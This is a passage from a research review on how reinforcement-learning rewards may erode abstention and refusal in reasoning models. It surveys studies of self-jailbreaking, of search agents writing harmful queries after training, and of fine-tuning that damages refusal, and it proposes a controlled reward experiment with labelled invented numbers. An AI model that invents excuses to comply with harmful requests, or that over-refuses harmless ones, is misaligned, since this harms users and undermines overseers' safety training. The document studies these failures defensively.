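They also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published checkpoint for each training stage. Each model starts as a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and goes through three stages: SFT, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and RLVR on mathematics and on instructions whose completion a program can check. Abstention improved for most kinds of question during the first two stages, then worsened after RLVR. The pattern was similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Because each checkpoint is compared with its immediate parent, this is better evidence against RLVR than any comparison between finished models. But every RLVR run had the same kind of reward, so the test can't show whether the reward or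 drift made abstention worse.

In the same series, abstention on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail dropped sharply during SFT, before any training that rewarded correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions. Tülu 3 may therefore have lost some abstention because its SFT examples didn't cover missing details and some because a later reward discouraged declining.

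Trace length had an effect too. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1-32B after between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. The weights were the same at every length, so the longer trace itself, rather than a difference in training, must have caused the decline. The model sometimes invented the missing information and then calculated with it, as Kirichenko and colleagues show with an example. Self-jailbreaking models similarly invent a harmless purpose for a request.

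### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it never notices that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two separately, using a language model to check whether the tested model recognised the missing information in its trace and whether it declined in its final answer. They tested R1-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in their original form, with an instruction to check for missing information before solving, and after GRPO training. The reward was +1 for declining an unanswerable question and −1 for declining an answerable one.

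They also built Judge-Then-Solve, which uses SFT on 1,091 examples to teach the model to begin its trace by judging whether the question is answerable, then uses GRPO to reward acting on that judgment. The table gives percentages of unanswerable questions.

| Version | R1-14B noticed | R1-14B declined | Qwen3 noticed | Qwen3 declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
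| Instruction to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| GRPO, paid for declining | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Gu and colleagues report that Qwen3's noticing rate after GRPO is 77.8 percent in their text but 69.4 percent in their main results. The table uses the 69.4 percent figure. The difference doesn't change the overall pattern.

When R1-14B noticed the problem, it declined about 41 percent of the time before GRPO and about 81 percent after. It would have declined 27 percent of the questions if training had improved only its noticing, and 37 percent if training had improved only the step from noticing to declining. That step accounts for most of the gain, so the original model failed largely because it did not act on what it had written.

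The instruction alone worked about as well as GRPO for both models. It changed no weights, so the models could still abstain when they recognised a problem. The instruction also moved the check to the start of the trace, before the model had started on a solution. R1-14B wrote 715 tokens on average with the instruction and 2,606 without it. We would expect this improvement if safety coverage were missing only deep in a trace, but also if the model had learned to prefer finishing a solution once it had begun one.

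Judge-Then-Solve nearly closed the gap between noticing that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it. This doesn't show what caused the gap, because the method adds new examples, introduces a new reward and moves the decision earlier, all at once. It also made the models more cautious. R1-14B went from answering every answerable question to answering 92.4 percent of them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar failure when they located the first sentence in each trace that mentioned missing information. It came within roughly the first quarter, but the models continued for the rest of the trace, often trying again to solve the problem. Although that first mention may have been tentative, the prompt had already warned that information might be missing and instructed the models to stop if it was. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning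 models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared reasoning and instruct versions from six model families. The gap between answering and abstaining was wider in the reasoning versions, which they attribute to reasoning training. That conclusion is too strong for at least one pair, because R1-8B was not trained from the instruct model they compared it with.

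Their training experiment shows that a long trace doesn't have to prevent abstention. They tried three rewards on four reasoning models: one for accuracy alone, one that also penalized length, and one that penalized whatever the model wrote after it first noticed the missing information. All three improved abstention in all four models. With the reward for accuracy alone, traces on unanswerable questions shortened only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens, so the models learned to decline after reasoning for almost as long as before.

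This result shows that long reasoning does not make abstention impossible, but it leaves open why the models stopped abstaining. All three rewards gave credit for correct abstentions, so none rewarded only answers. The training also gave the models direct practice at declining after long traces, which would correct the problem whether they had lacked such practice or earlier training had taught them not to decline.

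The pattern resembles what Yong and Bach found with harmful requests, where most self-jailbreaking traces identified the harm before the model complied. In both cases the model writes down a reason to stop and then carries on. This makes it more plausible that one habit, such as always following a trace with an answer, causes both failures. The resemblance doesn't show that training which weakens one also weakens the other.

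### Search agents that refuse until they search

Only one of these reinforcement learning experiments directly measured refusal of harmful requests. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruct models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a small Llama 3.2) to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine. After training, the researchers gave the models harmful requests, and another language model scored the safety of their responses and search queries from 0 to 100.

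Ordinary refusal barely changed. The Qwen models before and after training scored 92.5 and 91.8 for refusal, though not necessarily in that order, and the Llama models' scores were equally close. The trained models usually refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. But when Llama searched the web, it still wrote harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases, which its high refusal score did not reflect.

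The difference became much larger when the researchers forced the model to search before it could refuse. Query safety then fell by up to 68.6 percent for Qwen and 69.6 percent for Llama. In their main example, the instruct model searched for something safe and stopped, whereas the trained model made several harmful searches in a row, each for a different part of the task. The safety of the final responses also fell, but by less than half as much. The effect appeared with both PPO and GRPO and was larger with GRPO.

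Missing coverage is clearly part of the explanation. Instruction tuning had taught these models to refuse in conversation, but not to use a search tool safely. A separate test suggests they had this weakness before reinforcement learning. On 271 harmful requests, apparently with the search forced first, the search queries written by the instruct versions of Qwen and Llama averaged only 36.1 and 27.6 for safety. Scores that low cannot fall by nearly 70 points, so the largest reported losses must be percentage declines or refer to a different starting condition.

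Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints during 200 steps of training and found that the queries became less safe as the models answered more factual questions correctly. A gap in coverage can't explain this decline, because the forced search put every checkpoint in the same position and a fixed gap should have produced the same result each time. General drift doesn't fit well either, because it should have weakened ordinary refusal too. Refusal scores were above 90, which leaves room for a small loss but not one comparable to the loss of safety in the queries.

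Yang and colleagues argue that the reward teaches models to search for exactly what the user asked, because a query close to the wording of the question tends to find the answer. Instruction tuning had taught the models to reword harmful requests into safe ones. These two habits don't conflict on harmless questions, but on a harmful request, the model follows the habit that the reward strengthened and writes a harmful query.

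Their reward also favored giving an answer over giving none. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, while a wrong answer still earned between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on its format and on whether the search had found the right information. A response without an answer in the required format earned 0. If a group of five contained four equally rewarded wrong answers and one response with no answer, the response with no answer would have an advantage of −2, by the same arithmetic as before. The training therefore discouraged giving up even on questions the model could not answer. This may have contributed to the long sequences of searches, but no training run used a different reward for unanswered questions, so its effect is unknown.

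The reward seems to have trained away a related safe behaviour, the rewording of harmful searches, rather than refusal itself. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the activations that controlled how safe the queries were, and in Qwen it was almost unrelated to the refusal direction. Strengthening the refusal direction changed the wording of refusals but barely changed the queries. Over 200 steps, the activations at the start of the query moved about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of the query direction as they did in the instruct models.

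Yang and colleagues used this direction to change the reward. Before training, they computed it by comparing the instruct model's activations on harmful and safe searches. During training on harmless questions, they passed each search through a frozen copy of the instruct model and measured how far its activations pointed in the harmful direction, called the projection. They subtracted 16 times this projection from the reward. Only about 10 percent of Qwen's training queries and 14 percent of Llama's had a positive projection. The average projection was about 0.04, which would lower the reward by 0.64, from a maximum of 1.

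With the penalty, both models' queries were about as safe as the instruct models', and accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. A penalty on a random direction had no effect. The training still contained no harmful requests, so the models improved without direct practice at refusing them or searching safely for them. This supports the view that the reward caused the additional loss of safety. But the penalty carried information about harm, because the researchers had used harmful requests to find the direction it penalised. It also restored safety only to the level of the instruct models, whose queries were already weak on safety when a search came first, so the original gap remained. Each configuration was trained only once, and the test used the same forced search that had revealed the problem.

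### Does less abstention mean less refusal?

The experiments on unanswerable questions show that a reward can reduce abstention, and the search experiment shows that a reward can reduce another kind of safe behavior. The explanation that refusal is trained away also requires that discouraging abstention weakens refusal of harmful requests. Shi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues measured abstention, while Yang and colleagues measured refusal and the safety of searches. None of them reported both abstention and refusal for the same reinforcement learning run.

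The transfer that Shi and Liang and their colleagues observed is narrower, because it went from one set of questions to another while the reply, "I don't know", stayed the same. Training could make that reply less likely everywhere simply by lowering the probability of the phrase. A refusal on grounds of harm normally uses different words and depends on a different judgment, since the model may know how to fulfil the request.

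In their audit, Kini and colleagues found both lower abstention and lower refusal in the same distilled models, but did not test whether the models trained with GRPO refused harmful requests.

DeepSeek's models suggest that a model can become less likely to decline unanswerable questions without becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Liang and colleagues' tests, R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-V3 on all three benchmarks. On one of them, R1 declined 9.1 percent and V3 declined 31.2 percent. Yet R1 was safer than V3 in Zhou and colleagues' broadest test of harmful requests. R1's training included a separate reward for safety, which may have protected refusal while the reward for answers reduced abstention. The comparison is loose, because R1 was trained from V3's base model rather than from V3 and the two studies used different tests, but it shows that a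 lower abstention rate is a poor substitute for measuring refusal directly.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss of abstention in Shi and colleagues' experiment, even if it spread completely to refusal, would be too small to account for the worst failures by itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30 percent of unanswerable word problems to declining 8 percent, a fall of about 1.6 in log-odds. If refusal fell by the same amount, a model that complied with 5 percent of harmful requests would comply with about 21 percent. That would be a serious loss, but the rate would still be much lower than the 60 to 95 percent that Yong and Bach measured in self-jailbreaking models. The 1.6 shift would be larger than the increase of about 0.5 in log-odds that Cho and colleagues found after light RLVR training of a larger instruct model. These figures come from different models and amounts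 of training, so they can't measure the transfer.

If abstention and refusal share a mechanism, it most likely operates at the end of the trace, where the model has finished its analysis and must either answer or decline, whatever the reason for declining. A reward that strengthens the habit of answering at that point could weaken both. Refusals that come immediately after the prompt might survive, as ordinary refusal did in the search models. A test limited to direct requests and short responses could then miss the weakening of refusal at the end of a trace.

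There are also reasons to expect little transfer. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that abstaining for safety reasons may require another form of supervision, such as rewarding reasoning about norms. Their method rewards the model for stopping once it notices missing information, but a harmful request may not be missing any. Measuring both abstention and refusal in training runs that change only the reward, as in the next section's experiment, could settle the question.

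### Persistence in deployed agents

An agent that uses tools can fail to decline at many points in a task. It may accept a reasonable request, meet an obstacle that should make it stop, and keep looking for a way around it. The search models show how training might encourage this. They were rewarded more for a wrong answer than for no answer, and they kept searching until they found what they were asked for.

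For commercial agents, the same behavior is much harder to trace to a reward. Outsiders can observe the finished agent's behavior, but they usually can't see the training tasks, the rewards or the checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed results for abstention when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, and they could not investigate why because OpenAI does not disclose how the setting works.

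Several other causes could make an agent persist. It may have learned to from example traces that try one approach after another, as Ren and colleagues suggest for mathematics. Its instructions may tell it to finish the task without asking for help, or the software around the model may restart it whenever it stops. An outsider can test the last two by changing the instructions or the software, if the company allows it. To test the reward, someone has to train two copies of the model that differ only in what they are rewarded for, and if the model is closed, only its developer can do that. The company's account may be correct, but outsiders can't confirm that a reward was responsible unless the company publishes such a comparison or lets them run one.

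## A controlled experiment: neutral against completion-heavy rewards

To find out whether a reward weakens refusal, researchers need to train copies of one safety-trained model with different rewards, keep everything else the same, and measure harmful compliance in each copy. Some published studies come close. Tsvilodub and colleagues varied the reward but did not measure harmful compliance. Cho and colleagues measured harmful compliance but varied the algorithm, model size and task rather than the reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares rewards and measures harmful compliance, but its training prompts include harmful requests. The dispute here is about models that lose refusal after training on harmless requests.

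An experiment combining these parts would train copies of a model on harmless problems only, vary the reward and trace length, and test every copy on the same harmful prompts.

### The starting model and the training problems

Every copy should start from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint must still refuse most harmful requests, or the reward will have little refusal to train away. It must also be able to write long traces, but the SFT that teaches this often weakens refusal. One candidate is the Olmo 3 checkpoint from just before RLVR. If it refuses too rarely, the researchers can give it more safety training before they copy it. Every refusal in that training should come at the start of the response, because refusals inside the traces would close the coverage gap that the experiment is meant to test for.

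The researchers should measure both refusal and abstention before training. If the checkpoint almost never abstains, the two rewards will have nearly the same effect. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an instruction to check for missing information before solving sharply raised abstention. Including the same instruction in every training prompt would help by making abstention more common.

All copies train on the same mathematics problems, about a third of which leave out information needed to solve them. Shi and colleagues published a set of such problems, but the labels need checking because two of the researchers, reviewing a sample by hand, agreed only moderately on which problems were unanswerable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

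### The arms

An arm is a set of training runs with the same reward and the same limit on trace length. One arm gets no further training. The table gives the rewards for four other arms. Any answer to an unanswerable problem counts as wrong.

| Arm | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention on an answerable problem | Abstention on an unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | Average reward of the attempts in its group | Average reward of the attempts in its group |
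| Answer-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completion-heavy | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Justified abstention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unanswerable problems separate the answer-only reward from the completion-heavy one, because only the completion-heavy reward discourages abstention on them.

A formatting reward that looks neutral can still favour answering over abstaining. If the format requires a number in the answer box, every abstention loses the formatting credit. Liang and colleagues avoided this by having the model put "I don't know" in the same box as an ordinary answer, so both could earn the credit.

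Each of the four rewards needs two versions, one that trains with short traces of up to about 300 tokens and one that allows about 8,000. If a response that runs out of tokens gets a reward of 0, the model is trained to finish, which makes every reward partly completion-heavy. The researchers can prevent this by leaving unfinished responses out of the update in every arm and asking for brief reasoning in the short version.

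The last arm keeps the answer-only reward and the long limit but adds safety examples. In each example, a harmful prompt leads to a long trace that ends in refusal, and the depth of the refusal varies across examples. Training should include these examples throughout, so that the reward can't undo their effect before the test. Only this arm trains on harmful prompts, and none of those prompts may appear in the test. If resources allow, a companion arm could use the same number of refusals placed right after the prompt. Any difference between the two would then come from the position of the refusals, not their number.

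### What makes a reward neutral

A constant reward is the simplest neutral option, but it couldn't show how much refusal disappears through drift. GRPO only compares rewards within a group, so equal rewards leave the model unchanged, and this arm would duplicate the untrained one.

A random reward does produce updates. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. The random reward carried no information about code, but training with it also increased how often the model wrote Python, which it had no way to run. The share of solutions containing Python code rose from 65 percent to as much as 95.6 percent, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds.

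Shao and colleagues explain the result by GRPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 20 percent. A token with a probability of 90 percent can't rise by a fifth, since that would take it above 100 percent, so the rule never blocks its increases. But the rule blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 72 percent. Over many random updates, likely tokens therefore gain more than they lose, even though the average advantage under a random reward is zero. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they did not see the same rise within 650 steps, and runs with different random seeds improved or got worse by chance.

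Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, treats the question as open and lists three competing causes: clipping, test problems that leaked into the pretraining data, and the strength of the starting model.

A random reward can strengthen an existing habit, and that result matters more here than the disagreement between Shao and colleagues and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025).

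On mathematics problems, a safety-trained model tends most strongly to answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompt. They trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of meaningless tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A random reward on ordinary mathematics prompts might therefore strengthen the tendency to answer, even though it rewards answers and abstentions with equal probability.

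Researchers can remove the clipping effect by making only one update per batch of responses, because the new and old probabilities are then equal when the update is computed. A random reward would then be a simple way to test for drift, but it might not change a safety-trained model much. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward training and found clear gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only marginal ones in its instruct version. If the weights barely move, the random-reward run can't serve as a control for runs whose weights moved much further.

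Another option is to give equal credit for correct answers and justified abstentions on balanced data. Let q be the share of unanswerable problems and a the share of answerable ones that the model solves when it tries. A model that always answers earns (1 − q)a per problem on average, and one that always declines earns q. These are equal when

q = a / (1 + a)

If the model solves half of the answerable problems, a third of the set should be unanswerable. The justified-abstention arm meets this condition at the start if the checkpoint is about that accurate. If accuracy then rises to 80 percent, the unanswerable share would have to rise to 44 percent to keep the balance. This reward usefully teaches the model when to answer and when to stop. But it also gives the model practice at declining after a long trace, which may supply some of the missing coverage, so it is valuable as a separate arm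 but less suitable as the neutral one.

The neutral reward in the table avoids both problems by giving an abstention the average reward of the attempts in its group. In the earlier group of four correct answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, the seven attempts earn 0.57 on average, so the abstention also gets 0.57. Its advantage is then zero, and the advantages of the attempts sum to zero. The update still makes correct solutions more likely than wrong ones, but it doesn't directly push the model towards answering or abstaining. If all eight responses abstain, there is no average to use, and training should skip the group.

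An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov shows why the credit has to change with the model's success rate. They trained a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Saying that it follows earned a fixed reward, even when this was wrong. Saying that it doesn't follow earned a larger reward, but only with a valid justification. In control runs, a lottery replaced the check on the justification and gave the larger reward at random, as often as the starting model would have earned it, so the expected rewards were the same at the start. In one setting, when the conclusion didn't follow, the correct verdict initially earned 95 percent as much on average as the wrong one. All four runs with the real check recovered from an early decline and gave the correct verdict on 68 to 85 percent of these problems, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The models trained with the real check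 had become better at justifying the verdict, which raised its expected reward, whereas the odds in the lottery stayed the same however good the justification was.

The moving credit is the best choice for the main neutral arm because the model still learns mathematics, so its training is much like that of the other arms. The arithmetic of GRPO implies that this reward is neutral, but a pilot run should check that it is in practice. Abstention on new unanswerable problems should end roughly where it began. If it falls, the reward isn't neutral for this model.

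A useful extra arm would be a version of the lottery that rewards answers at random, at the starting success rate, and gives abstentions nothing. This would initially push the model to answer as strongly as the answer-only arm does, without teaching it which answers are correct. If refusal fell equally in both arms, the likely cause would be the pressure to answer rather than better mathematical reasoning.

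### Keeping the comparison fair

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that reported gains from RLVR often mix real improvement with other effects. A trained model may get more attempts at each problem than the model it is compared with, it may answer questions it used to leave unanswered, or its pretraining data may have included the test problems. They propose a minimum reporting standard that includes equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, a record of abstentions and a check for leaked test problems.

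In one comparison by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. An accuracy score can hide this difference, because the two models were almost equally accurate on the questions both attempted (17.4 and 17.1 percent). But R1-32B, which learned from distillation alone, left only 76 unanswered, so this comparison doesn't show that a reward caused the loss of abstention. Tu and colleagues did not compare rewards that differ in one component, because this would have required more training runs.

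Their standard also doesn't account for how far training moved each model. A completion-heavy run might lose more refusal because its weights changed more. To control for this, researchers can save checkpoints often and compare the arms at the same KL divergence from the starting model, averaged per token over a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Cho and colleagues' worst-case limit on the loss of safety supports this control because the limit grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. The set should contain no harmful prompts. A model that has stopped refusing has changed its distribution on those prompts, so matching the arms there would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

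Trace length also needs to be controlled at test time, because the reward can change it. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, the average trace on unanswerable problems fell from 1,261 tokens to 243 with a length penalty. Researchers comparing the two rewards should therefore test each model at the same short and long trace lengths. They should also have every model continue the same partial traces, written by the starting model and cut at set points.

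One version of one judge should rate all the final answers, with no information about which arm produced them, and the traces should get a separate score. Tu and colleagues recommend scoring the same responses with several versions of the judge's prompt and reporting how much the results vary. If harmful compliance differs by 5 points between two arms but rewording the judge's prompt changes it by 6, the result isn't reliable.

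Their check for leaked problems could also be adapted to harmful prompts. They showed models the first 80 percent of each test problem and checked whether they could still give the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58.0 percent of the problems in MATH-500 and for none from a newer competition. If a starting model can complete prompts from a well-known safety benchmark, it may have seen them in safety training, and its refusals of those prompts could be unusually hard to train away. The experiment should therefore include at least one set of harmful prompts newer than the starting model.

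The researchers also need to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer. The justified-abstention arm and the arm with safety examples could each lower harmful compliance by making the model decline almost everything. Without this test, that over-refusal would look like a recovery of good judgment.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They show the percentage of harmful prompts a model complies with when researchers fix the length of its traces. The trained models have the same KL divergence from the starting model.

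| Model | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 8 |
| After the neutral reward | 5 | 20 |
| After the completion-heavy reward | 15 | 35 |

The neutral reward does not discourage refusal, yet training with it raises harmful compliance by 12 points on long traces, with no change on short ones. The completion-heavy reward adds 10 points on short traces and a further 15 on long ones. A little under half of the total 27-point rise on long traces would therefore have occurred with the neutral reward.

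The push does more damage on long traces than on short ones when measured in percentage points (15 against 10), but less when measured in log-odds (0.77 against 1.21). Percentage points are closer to what users would experience, but training acts more directly on log-odds, so the test of the mechanism should use log-odds. The researchers should commit to a scale before they see the results, so that they can't report whichever one supports their preferred explanation.

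The 12-point rise in compliance after neutral training has two possible explanations. The neutral-trained model may write traces that lead it into states where refusal was always weak, as the coverage gap predicts, or its weights may have changed in a way that affects refusal only late in a trace. To test this, the researchers give the starting model partial traces written by the neutral-trained model and let it continue. If the starting model then complies about 20 percent of the time, the traces explain the rise. If it still complies only about 8 percent of the time, the changed weights explain it.

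The next table shows what other results could look like, again with invented percentages and the same starting rates of 5 and 8.

| Pattern | Neutral, short | Neutral, long | Completion-heavy, short | Completion-heavy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap alone | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Push alone | 5 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Interaction: the push acts mainly in long traces | 5 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| General drift | 15 | 23 | 15 | 23 |

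If missing safety coverage is the only cause, refusal weakens only in long traces, whichever reward is used. If the only cause is that the completion-heavy reward trains refusal away, that reward raises the log-odds of complying by the same amount in short and long traces, while the neutral reward leaves them unchanged. General drift produces the same rise under either reward.

The interaction row is what we would expect if the completion-heavy reward mainly strengthens the step from a finished trace to an answer. Without the neutral arm, a rise from 8 to 50 percent on long traces could look like a coverage gap, since short traces hardly changed.

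If the trained-away explanation is right, the answer-only arm should also show rates of harmful compliance and abstention between those of the completion-heavy arm and the two arms that credit abstention. If abstention falls but refusal doesn't, the explanation's central claim, that losing abstention weakens refusal, fails at least for that model.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose the researchers want to tell a harmful compliance rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The usual formula for the number of prompts in each arm is

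n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.10 and 0.15, it gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682. A slightly stricter version gives 686, so about 690 prompts per arm is a reasonable target. Many safety benchmarks are smaller. With the 313 prompts that Yong and Bach used, the second rate would have to be about 18 percent to give the same chance of detection.

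Detecting an interaction takes more data. In the invented example, the push adds 5 points more on long traces than on short ones. Detecting those extra 5 points would take about 1,760 prompts for each combination of reward and length, if the four sets of prompts were separate. Using the same prompts in every arm should reduce the number, because differences in how hard the prompts are to refuse then cancel out.

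These calculations treat each arm as a single fixed model, but two runs with the same reward and different random seeds can produce models with different true rates. If those rates vary across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 4 runs per arm are enough to detect a 5-point difference between rewards. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the researchers need about 17 runs per arm, however many prompts they use. Testing one run per arm on a thousand prompts would give precise rates for those two models but little evidence about the effect of the rewards.

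Random rewards can produce far more variation than that. Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint 16 times on the same stored responses, with different random rewards in each run. Average accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who made only one run would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing, but could have happened on the best run and concluded that they work very well. Rewards that depend on the answer should give steadier results, but a pilot would have to measure how much refusal varies between runs. The reward comparisons by Yang, Liang and their colleagues can't show this variation, since each setting had only one run.

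The experiment needs a manageable amount of computing time for small models. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, and about 70 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. With nine trained arms, four seeds per arm would take 36 runs, or about 5,400 hours at the larger size, and seventeen seeds per arm would take about 23,000 hours. Traces of 8,000 tokens could raise both figures. It would be sensible to pilot every arm with two or three seeds, estimate the spread, and then use most of the remaining runs to test the neutral and completion-heavy rewards with long traces.

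### How the results could mislead

Fixing the trace length shows whether the reward affects refusal directly, but it hides any effect the reward has by making traces longer. If the completion-heavy reward doubles trace length in ordinary use, and long traces weaken refusal, then the reward is still responsible for the extra harmful compliance. The researchers should therefore also report results without fixing the length. Comparing at equal KL divergence has a similar drawback, because a reward might weaken refusal by moving the model further from its starting point. Results after an equal number of training steps would include that effect.

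If the arms don't differ, the reason could simply be that training was too light, as it may have been in Cho and colleagues' runs on instruct models. Before interpreting this result, the researchers should check that mathematics accuracy rose in the arms that reward correct answers and that abstention fell under the completion-heavy reward. If neither changed, the experiment hasn't tested the effect of pushing the model toward completion.

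Small models may also respond differently from large ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, smaller models were less likely to benefit from random and other uninformative rewards. A reward that helped one model family often did nothing for another or made it worse, so the researchers recommend testing on several families. If a reward trained refusal away in one 7-billion-parameter model, that would show it can happen, but not that it did happen in a commercial model many times its size.

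The starting checkpoint can also make the results misleading, even if it refuses often before training, because two checkpoints with the same refusal rate may not be equally easy to change. Mao and colleagues found a difference of this kind in arithmetic. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5 percent of a set of problems, but after the same training with a reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best from the other reached 55 percent. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment from at least one other safety-trained checkpoint before generalizing from it.

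## What a successful repair does and does not prove

Repairing a model that has stopped refusing takes far less compute than training dozens of copies with different rewards, but a quick recovery does not show why the model stopped. If a few safety examples bring refusal back, the cause may have been missing coverage, with the model lacking only those examples. Training may also have pushed the model away from refusing, but so shallowly that a few examples could reverse it.

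### Why a quick recovery fits either cause

Yong and Bach report the best-known result of this kind. They added 50 of the 1,000 safety traces in STAR-1 to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then trained the same starting model on the mixture. The new model refused more than 95 percent of the harmful requests on two benchmarks and reasoned as well as s1.1-7B.

Strictly speaking, the safety examples prevented the loss of refusal rather than reversing it, because they were included throughout training. The reasoning training also didn't use a reward, so the result can't show whether 50 examples would undo the effect of reward-based training.

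About 37 percent of the new model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. In these responses, the model made up an excuse for the user and then refused anyway. We would expect this if the examples had taught it to refuse from states that earlier safety training missed. But its compliance score also fell. If the score was already lower at the end of the prompt, where Yong and Bach had measured s1.1-7B, the examples made the model less compliant before it wrote any excuse. That looks more like undoing an earlier shift toward compliance.

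In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took chat models that almost never gave harmful answers and damaged their refusal behavior by fine-tuning them on 100 harmless examples. Harmful compliance rose to as much as 85.7 percent. A few safety examples restored refusal, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut harmful compliance by 50 percent without any training. Before the damage, these models had refused from the start of the reply, so their safety training had covered that state. Inside the damaged models, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher.

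*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safe example restored safety in models that had been fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of harmful ones. The method isn't ordinary fine-tuning, because it also uses a projection that exploits how few directions the safety signal occupies. Still, the harmful training had pushed the models directly towards compliance, so the small number of examples needed for a repair is little evidence about what caused the failure. This also applies to the 700 selected examples that Yin and colleagues used to repair the distilled R1 models.

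Let p be the probability of refusing from some point in a trace, and suppose the model has a separate log-odds of refusing for each such point. One step of SFT on a refusal raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If a model that never learned to refuse there and a model that lost the behavior both start at p = 0.05, their histories make no difference, because they take steps of the same size and both need a rise of 5.9 in log-odds to reach 95 percent. In a real network, history might matter because the model that once refused may have kept some of what it learned, but a researcher would need a comparison model to detect the difference.

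### What the safety examples had to contain

The content of the examples is more informative than their number. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-32B and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, plus 100 harmless requests. They varied the trace before the refusal. One set used the traces R1 wrote by default. Another used long traces R1 wrote under instructions to refuse at once and not look for alternatives. In the short set, GPT-4o wrote a brief analysis, and in the template set it went through a fixed list of harm categories. The last set had an empty trace and a stock refusal.

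The table averages their results over the four models, in percent. The second column covers plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Safety data | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, all requests | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| R1's default traces | 10.5 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 1.8 |
| Improved long traces | 1.0 | 5.7 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
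| Short traces | 3.5 | 6.8 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| Template traces | 5.0 | 4.2 | 64.1 | 9.3 |
| Empty traces | 30.0 | 31.5 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

Short and template traces worked about as well as improved long ones. (The test had only 50 harmful questions, so gaps of a few points mean little.) This similarity counts against the view that a model needs long safety traces because its failures happen in long traces. So does the result for R1's default traces, which were long and ended safely but helped much less.

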